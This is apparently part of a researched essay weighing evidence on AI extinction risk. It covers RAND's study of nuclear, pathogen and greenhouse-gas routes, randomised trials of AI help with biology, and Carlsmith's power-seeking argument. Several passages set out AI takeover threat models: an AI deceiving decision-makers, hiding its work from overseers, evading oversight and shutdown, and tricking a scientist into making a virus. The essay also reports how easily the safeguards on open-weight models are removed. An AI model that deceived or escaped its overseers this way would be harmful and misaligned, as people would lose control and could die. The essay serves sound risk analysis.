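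Imperiale and Casadevall provide a more useful check because they applied criteria they had developed earlier for risky experiments on viruses. The criteria are whether the research addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether scientists can minimise the risks. They concluded that mirror molecules largely meet these criteria but mirror organisms do not. Although they had found a weakness in the argument about immunity, they still thought the risks of making mirror organisms far outweighed the benefits.

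Most of the remaining dispute is about how much else to restrict. According to Gizmodo, John Glass, another of the 38 authors, told the journal *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror cells would be bad, but some scientists argue that research on mirror life has potential benefits. WHO reports that some want to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles a cell's proteins. That would leave a wide safety margin, but it might deprive drug makers of a good way to produce mirror proteins. The British specialists said chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror drugs in bulk, and warned that a ban on all mirror research would halt useful work. Adamala and colleagues think other production methods will be enough. They may be right, but the benefits of going further are probably larger than their article suggests.

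A few scientists are still interested in the organism itself. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) reports on meetings in Japan about making mirror life. Speakers discussed the risks, but they also described possible new drugs and materials, such as mirror silk, and estimated what these might be worth.

### What the case means for the objection about AI

Few specialists reject the warning about mirror bacteria, even though the bacteria do not exist. Anyone who thinks a danger must have killed people, or at least exist, before scientists call for restraint would have to reject it. This makes the strictest version of the objection to the 2023 statement on AI hard to defend, at least for measures that have few drawbacks.

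But the case also supports the critics' demand for specific steps. The 1992 warning made a similar claim in brief, and 27 years later a public agency was still funding work on mirror cells. The 2024 warning described the pathway in detail, and the known projects stopped within months. The comparison is imperfect because the technology was much closer by 2024. Still, the detail gave sceptics specific claims to challenge, which Andrew Ng did not have in the scenarios he called vague. The British specialists could question whether the bacterium would cause disease, and Imperiale and Casadevall could cite an experiment on antibodies.

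The closest parallel with AI is that Hinton and Bengio, like some of the 38, warned about a technology they had helped to advance. But giving up mirror bacteria required very little sacrifice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, says mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage. AI is more like nuclear weapons in this respect, and companies already sell it to millions of people. A one in 10,000 chance of disaster may be reason enough to abandon a project that is decades from completion and has few uses, but it is much harder to ask people to accept the same reason for abandoning a technology they use every day.

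Fewer things also have to be true for mirror bacteria to kill people than for loss of control over AI to do so. A bacterium, unlike a misaligned AI, needs no aims or plan, and well-understood chemistry explains why it might escape immune systems. Regulators would also find it harder to decide what to forbid in AI, because the same system may help one person design a drug and another make a poison. Research on mirror life has a natural limit at the bacterium, which could reproduce, unlike a mirror protein, even if scientists argue about how far short of that limit to stop.

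AI researchers are better placed in one way, though, because the systems they study already exist. The British specialists noted that nobody will understand many of the risks of mirror life unless someone creates it, which the warning asks people not to do. AI researchers can already test whether current systems help with dangerous tasks or resist being switched off. These tests may not predict how much more capable systems will behave, but they can show whether some of the early steps toward harm are real.

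## RAND's search for a way AI could cause extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, whose colleagues had compared AI with nuclear war and pandemics the year before, started with human extinction and looked for a way that an AI could cause it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria worked in the opposite direction, from an organism to what it might kill. The RAND researchers concluded that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI, but that one of the three methods they examined could in principle kill everyone, and they could not rule out another.

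### A hypothesis to disprove

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and wrote the report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. He began as a sceptic. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are, at least to him, "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". Forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but his team doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers.

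The RAND team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis rested on the idea that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. The researchers asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

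The RAND team chose nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate because people commonly see these as existential threats. The choice was practical, since scientists have studied all three for decades, but the team did not base it on what an advanced AI would be likely to do.

One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one in three areas would not prove it. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a merely plausible scenario would not be enough.

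### Warheads, pathogens and industrial gases

The team reached a different result for each method.

| Method | Could it kill everyone? | What an AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not, with the warheads that now exist | Overcome the safeguards on their use |
| Pathogens | Possibly | Carry out an attack, then reach people who had isolated themselves |
| Potent greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | Organise production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it |

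Nine countries have just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Each would have to kill about 670,000 people to kill all eight billion directly. A warhead might kill that many in a crowded city, but there are far fewer than 12,000 such cities, and many people live far from any of them. Vermeer adds that the warheads could not contaminate all the world's farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. His team concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

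The comparison with the asteroid is weaker than the count of warheads, because nobody knows how little ash it would take to kill all humans. The *Lancet* commission on threats to health disagrees with RAND. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission said nuclear war has "extinction potential" and argued that famine would affect every region. But a famine can reach every region and still leave survivors in each, so RAND's conclusion seems better supported.

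For pathogens, Vermeer gives a simple sum. If a disease killed 99.99% of humanity, the survivors would number

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The figure of 800,000 survivors may be too reassuring, though, because they could be scattered. If they were simply the people who happened to resist the disease, a town of 10,000 would have about one. Survivors on a remote island that the disease never reached would still be living together.

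The team thought that engineered disease might kill nearly everyone it reached, and that the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but in the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the authors could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

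Other claims in circulation are looser. For example, Broad and Metz write in *AI could possibly end humanity* that a single gallon of anthrax could end human life if suitably distributed. All the difficulty is in distributing it suitably, and RAND's team at least tried to work out what that would involve.

The third method was to overheat the planet. Vermeer's team did not think ordinary global warming could cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide, and these stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing less of them than the mass of plastic people produce each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They did not declare the hypothesis false, because they could not see how AI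 would be instrumental in carrying it out.

The study did not refute the team's hypothesis, but the reason the team had given for it failed, because being adaptable and dispersed would not save people from a planet that was too hot everywhere.

The authors also conceded that a capable enemy might combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. Survivors of one disaster would be more exposed to the next. If a second catastrophe killed 99% of Vermeer's 800,000 survivors, 8,000 would remain, not far above his minimum. Examining each method alone therefore understates the danger, though an AI that combined them would have more to organise and conceal.

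Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made much the same point as Vermeer did about tangible concerns. He told Broad and Metz that he would worry about an escaped virus killing millions long before an escaped AI. Both men's views are well founded when the concern is millions of deaths. They are somewhat weaker when the concern is extinction, because nuclear war, one of Vermeer's two tangible threats, is also the method of extinction his team came closest to ruling out.

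### The four capabilities

From the three scenarios the team worked out what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing until too late;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

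The team thinks an AI that lacked any of these would fail. The fourth matters in the last stage of each scenario, because once most people had died, power stations and data centres would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would shut down too while it still had survivors to find.

Robots might eventually fill that gap. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But running a power grid would take much more than robots that can do harm, and Richards and colleagues argued that an AI would need a fully automated economy before it could do without people.

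Multiplying the chances of the four capabilities would understate the risk, as it would with Rasmussen's pumps, because the capabilities probably share causes. An AI clever enough to take over a chemical industry would probably also be good at persuading people. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

He still insists that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The pathogen scenario requires someone to search for survivors for a long time while they try to stay alive, which would have to be deliberate. According to the RAND report, an AI would have to hide its work on the gases from human observers, so it could not be acting unintentionally.

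People who fear misaligned AI usually argue that it could kill people without intending to. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for years. He told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News, that an AI might only aim to run more computers. If it had no reason to preserve a habitat for people, it might change the world in ways they could not survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI can behave dangerously without malevolence.

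Part of this disagreement is about words. An AI that killed people because they were in its way would be using their deaths as a means, so it would meet RAND's first condition even if it hated no one. Death as a side effect is the harder case. The argument from secrecy fails there, because an AI that hides a project must expect people to object to it but need not want them dead. The RAND team is probably right that extinction by warheads or pathogens would require intent, and even with greenhouse gases it is hard to think of another reason to heat the planet so much. But the team's claim covers only these three methods, and Soares is describing a different way that people could die.

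### Could an AI reach nuclear weapons?

An AI that started a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people, even if the war left survivors. According to The Sociable, Vermeer and his colleagues considered three ways this could happen. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, using false claims about an adversary or manipulated technical data. Or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the nuclear systems.

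In *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story printed in the Los Angeles Times, Ortutay and Chan report that the team thought none of these could lead to a launch "at present" because nuclear command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments chose to put AI into the decision chain or if an AI got into the systems without permission.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that an AI could break into nuclear facilities. She told CNN that they are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the public internet, and that engineers build them to a much stricter standard than ordinary software. She gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities but could get in only on a USB drive.

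Stuxnet supports her point about remote hacking, but it still got into its target. An air gap stops an AI that can act only over the internet, but not one that can persuade or trick a person into carrying something across, which is the third capability on RAND's list. However, Stuxnet attacked equipment for enriching uranium, which tells us little about whether anyone could take over a launch system.

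Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made a different criticism in the same story. He complained that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI amplifies some of the risks of nuclear war, but thinks the material danger is still in the weapons themselves. His argument doesn't rule out an AI gaining access to them, but it does suggest that having fewer warheads would help whatever the trigger. Vermeer also recommends reducing the number of warheads.

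An AI might also make nuclear war more likely without having access to launch systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that an AI arms race between two nuclear states could turn military and raise the chance of a first strike. A change in cyber espionage that let one state see more of the other's secrets could also raise that chance. This argument is four years old, but it depends only on how rival governments behave, not on how capable AI was at the time.

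The historical record gives some support to the routes that depend on human error. The *Lancet* commission counted 21 close calls with nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010, or about one every three years, as well as 22 accidents. Several of the best-known close calls began with false warnings of an attack, which an AI could in principle produce or make more convincing. Deception therefore seems a more plausible way for AI to lead to nuclear war than a takeover of the missiles. The pathway is still grade 3, because no AI is known to have brought a country close to a launch.

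### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complained that the team never explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its main objection was to the order of events, since conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory to take it over. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people.

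The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would not cause extinction by itself, but an AI that already ruled the world could take centuries to kill the rest.

A commenter said the post rested on too many unsupported assumptions and that losing control to an AI would not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. He said the Observatory should name a method RAND had missed. The Observatory's side answered that a ruler can make some of its subjects build weapons or kill the others, as past genocides show, and that an AI in lasting control would have billions of years to cause extinction.

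The Observatory is right that RAND used an unnecessarily strict test by looking for a way to kill everyone while people could still fight back. The Observatory's point about genocide is also supported by what happened in the Netherlands, where the occupiers deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews after the surrender.

But the argument assumes the hard step of gaining and keeping control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and most expected to live. People who learned that their new ruler meant to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender. Occupiers also need workers, and so would an AI until it had the fourth of RAND's capabilities. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting, and an AI would have to defeat every country before it could count on unlimited time.

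RAND has studied this step separately. Two months before Vermeer's report, a RAND witness described to American lawmakers an AI that escapes its confines and acts beyond human control, according to The Washington Times (2025). RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs.

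Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts found current AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, the systems would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's list also includes concealment and access, but it adds the ability to run without people. It makes sense that the Safety Report leaves this out, because an AI might escape control while it still relied on human technicians. Loss of control could therefore come well before any ability to cause extinction, and people might have some time to recover from it.

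### Why not more warheads?

Breakthrough Journal found an inconsistency in the study. RAND had imagined an AI that could secretly take over enough of the chemical industry to overheat the planet. The magazine asked why the same AI "couldn't figure out how to make more warheads".

A partial answer to the objection is that chemical plants already exist all over the world, while bombs need uranium or plutonium, which is slow to produce and which inspectors watch closely. The objection is still a good one, because the team held the number of warheads at what countries have now but let the production of greenhouse gases grow to whatever the scenario needed. If it had treated both methods alike, it would have had to say that today's arsenals could not cause extinction and that larger ones might. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, said almost the same thing at a panel that The Debrief reported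 on. He said that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly would.

The magazine slightly overstates RAND's findings when it says RAND found extinction by AI plausible through geoengineering, since the team was unsure what AI would contribute. The magazine concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI, because a nuclear holocaust would be unthinkable even if some people survived.

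### From three known methods to unknown ones

How much a fruitless search tells us depends on how likely it was to find something. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that some workable method of extinction exists, and that a search like RAND's would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a method exists becomes

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the search had only a 10% chance of finding the method, because a very capable AI would probably use something nobody has thought of, the probability is about 47%, hardly lower than at the start. The inputs are invented, but the two sides do disagree about how likely such a search is to find the method. A reader who thinks an AI would have to use known weapons can learn a good deal from RAND's study, while someone who agrees with Soares will learn very little.

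RAND's team examined three methods, judged one physically capable of causing human extinction, and could not rule out a second. Anyone who expected humans to be safe from all three should have become somewhat more worried.

Some of the obstacles the team found would also apply to methods nobody has listed. Whatever method an AI used, people would have to fail to stop it in time, and the AI would have to keep operating as human society collapsed. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that any argument for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. A disaster's bad start doesn't show that any of them would. Those who reply to RAND that an AI would find another way still have to explain this. But Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking one pathway reduces only the risk from that pathway, so RAND's doubts about nuclear weapons can't be extended to all other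 methods.

The dispersal of humans is the obstacle that applies least well to unknown methods. Warheads and germs have to reach people one place at a time, but a change to the atmosphere reaches everybody. An unknown method that worked this way would remove the strongest reason for thinking humans are hard to kill.

Moon has since co-written *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which derives three indicators of AI risk from models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems, rather than starting from a list of weapons. Such indicators might warn of a danger even if nobody had foreseen how it would cause harm, but they would not give Andrew Ng an account of how people would die.

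Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, saying a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits. But this overlooks that people can value the benefits highly and still give them up if the danger is likely enough, and his team declined to estimate how likely it is. His other recommendations don't depend on such an estimate. Fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics would protect people from each other as well as from an AI. He supports research on AI safety because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

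## AI-assisted biological weapons: the pathway with the most evidence

Researchers have tested the path from AI to biological weapons more thoroughly than any other path from AI to mass death. It is also the easiest to compare with pandemics, because the last steps, infection and death, are the same whether or not AI helped make the pathogen. It is still unclear how much AI helps with the earlier steps. In controlled studies, AI has helped beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but it has not clearly helped them finish difficult laboratory work.

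### From intent to infection

Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have to get through six broad stages, and researchers know much more about some than others.

| Stage | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Intent | Attacks are rare, but nobody has measured whether AI makes anyone more likely to want one |
| Knowledge | AI helps beginners, sometimes greatly, in several controlled studies |
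| Laboratory skill | Mid-2025 models gave no clear benefit in one large randomised trial |
| Production | The same trial covered a small part of this, with a harmless stand-in |
| Release | Experts have graded written plans |
| Spread | Past pandemics show how germs spread, but nobody knows how well an engineered one would |

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology there, says that getting information out of a model is only "one small step" on a long pathway, and that the risk is very hard to test from end to end. Researchers therefore study the stages separately, much as Rasmussen's team tested pumps instead of waiting for a meltdown.

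Almost no one currently gets past the first stage. David Manheim, who runs a small research group on long-term risks, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the skill and resources to build a deadly biological weapon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive, which could make an attack more likely.

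AI companies see some of the requests people make, but they can't easily tell why people make them. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, Anthropic blocked a request for help with research that would have made a virus more harmful. The company acknowledged that the same research could lead to better vaccines.

### Biology on a screen

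AI's effect is clearest at the knowledge stage. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With access to several leading AI models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers could compare the beginners with AI to experts who had only the internet on four of the eight sets of problems, and the beginners did better on three.

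The AI models often did even better alone. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22% and beginners with AI scored 28%, but the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The beginners were probably using AI badly, so more practised users may get better results with it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

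Other evidence is more alarming but harder to interpret. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said one had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, with a deviousness he found chilling. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports the companies' reply that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman's experience shows that a chatbot can produce worrying text, but measuring uplift requires comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't.

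### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

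The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher success rates than the actual ones.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group scored slightly lower, but it would have scored higher if two more of its members had finished, so the result does not suggest that AI made people less successful. The result is evidence against the forecasters' expectation that AI would more than double the success rate. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

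Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although they put the probability of at least some benefit at 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to trust it less than the planned comparison.

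For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 1.32 would give about 9%, and using the top of the interval would give about 16%. Most beginners would still fail, but a low success rate is less reassuring if many people try, or if one person can keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

The AI group also got further before failing. Its members did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the end of the DNA assembly task. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the weeks that AI was helping them.

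### Was it a lack of skill or bad advice?

Many people attributed the result to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, one of the two microbiologists who assessed the case against mirror organisms, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly germ is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Someone also has to work out why an experiment failed and fix it, which a textbook alone can't teach.

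What held participants back matters because better AI can correct bad advice faster than it can teach manual skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for the DNA assembly task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded.

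The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with 12 in 56, or 21%, on the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That is probably an overestimate, because people careful enough to catch the AI's mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues give good reason to think manual skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

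In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that tacit knowledge covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. A supervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the organisers had expected to be harder. But Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. That claim fits less well with the trial, in which 144 of 153 people did not complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory.

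### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies, so the trial does not show whether a beginner could acquire either. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. These choices probably made success easier than it would be for a lone attacker. However, participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, which made success harder.

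The trial's greatest limitation is its date, because four leading models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best AI can do. The account published by METR proposes a new trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, a small sum for an AI company, and the main constraint is finding people who can run such trials well. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models.

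The newest controlled study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested only written plans. People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans with or without an AI model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it. The AI's instructions sometimes matched those of an expert teacher, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only in plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, and not in plans for biological ones. Their threshold for a mass-casualty attack was 100 casualties, far below the million deaths that would make a catastrophe.

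This result may differ from the large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured because the tasks were different. A person can answer separate questions much more accurately and still write a plan that fails at one stage. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A trial of beginners may therefore exclude the people AI helps most.

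### How companies rate their own models

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is weaker than a finding that the models do help. Companies used to cite the fact that their models scored below human experts on biology tests, but the models then overtook the experts. Their risk ratings rose partly because the tests no longer offered reassurance, even though nobody had seen a beginner make a weapon.

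Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, distinguish between help with known weapons and help in creating novel ones. A beginner would most likely copy an existing germ, whose effects have known limits. A novel germ might be worse than anything in nature, but designing one would probably take experts. The laboratory trial is relevant almost entirely to the danger from known weapons. The trial author writing for METR expects it to be substantially harder to study whether AI helps expert teams with novel designs.

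Some evidence suggests that AI can help experts design new organisms. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Those viruses do not infect people, and specialists did the laboratory work. This is still far from creating a germ that spreads among humans and evades their defences.

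Outsiders have only partly checked the companies' ratings. AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, but it acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly shared the results with governments and the companies. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no company's report on a model met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. Their own study is more open about its method than most, but several of them work for Amazon, which also develops AI. Even the laboratory trial was partly funded by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

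A company's precautions also apply only to the models it controls. Guerra's team at RAND tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They were about as capable as the leading commercial ones, and removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Commercial safeguards have gaps too, since about 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

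### Xing and Larsen on working through people

In these studies, a person uses AI as a tool. In the September 2026 story carried by Scripps News, CNN asked whether an AI could pursue such a project for its own ends. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, gave two reasons for doubt. First, laboratory work takes skill. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, where one piece in the wrong order makes the whole thing collapse, and said that if a design were enough, developing drugs would be easy. Second, supplies are controlled. Blueprints for chemical weapons are on the internet, but such weapons are rare because laws and police restrict the materials.

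Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, imagined a superintelligent AI that tricks a person into making a virus and releasing it. Many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so he found it easy to picture a much cleverer system misusing their trust.

Xing's first obstacle mostly does not apply in Larsen's scenario, because an experienced scientist has the skill that the beginners in the trial lacked. The second is also weaker, because a scientist in a working laboratory has legitimate access to supplies. Xing's comparison with chemical weapons may also overstate the protection, because germs multiply, unlike chemicals. But an experienced scientist is also more likely than a beginner to recognise that an experiment is dangerous, and colleagues, safety committees and suppliers would have chances to notice it too.

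Larsen's scenario also moves the difficulty to an earlier step, because the AI must want a deadly virus, know how to design one that works, and deceive specialists about their own subject for as long as the work takes. The uplift studies offer some evidence on the second requirement and none on the other two. Xing asked for a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes policy, and most of that chain is missing for Larsen's scenario. Xing's objections are strong against current systems and against a person working alone, but they don't show that persuasion could never work.

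### AI as part of pandemic risk

An AI-assisted attack that kills millions is grade 3 on the four grades of clarity, though researchers have tested more steps of this pathway than of any other danger from AI. That is enough to include AI in pandemic policy. Suppose a deliberate pandemic has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 60 million people. The expected loss is 60,000 lives a year, and AI would add 24,000 if it raised the chance by 40%. Nobody knows the chance of an attack, and the trial's estimate for a laboratory task can't be applied to a whole attack. But the calculation shows why a modest increase in the chance could matter when an attack would kill so many people.

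Governments have begun to act on this basis. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. RAND recommends combining limits on access to dangerous information, checks on orders of genetic material, early detection of misuse, and a fast response to an attack, because someone will probably find a way around any single defence.

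The evidence does not show that AI could help someone cause human extinction. No uplift study has tested whether AI could help anyone make a germ far worse than those of past pandemics, or spread it to the isolated communities that RAND's team saw as the main obstacle to extinction.

There is also no evidence of an AI taking this path by itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public sign that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a germ. In RAND's pathogen scenario, humans carry out the attack, and in every uplift study a person sets the goal.

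## Loss of control: the chain of premises and the evidence for each link

Loss of control over AI could cause deaths without any person intending to kill. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke this pathway into six premises and estimated the probability of each. By October 2026 there was fairly good evidence for the early premises but hardly any for the last steps, in which an AI gains power over the physical world and keeps running without people.

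### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. At the time, he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

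Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, as on a branch of an event tree.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
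| Some systems in use will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise that safe systems would be hard to build, because he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless a system deliberately hid them. He was also cautious about the step from a trillion dollars of damage to humans losing all power. That much damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but would leave humans in charge.

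He rounded the result to 5% and warned readers not to rely on it. Using his lowest and highest figures for each premise gave a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025 he announced a move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, where he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no end date and isn't limited to the six premises, so it does not show how much his view of the original argument has changed.

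None of the six premises requires that anyone die, because an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense could also leave humanity alive but without any power. An argument for extinction therefore needs a seventh premise, that the catastrophe kills everyone. If half of these catastrophes did, his 5.1% estimate for catastrophe would become about 2.6% for extinction, but nobody has a good reason for choosing a half.

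### Why an AI might seek power

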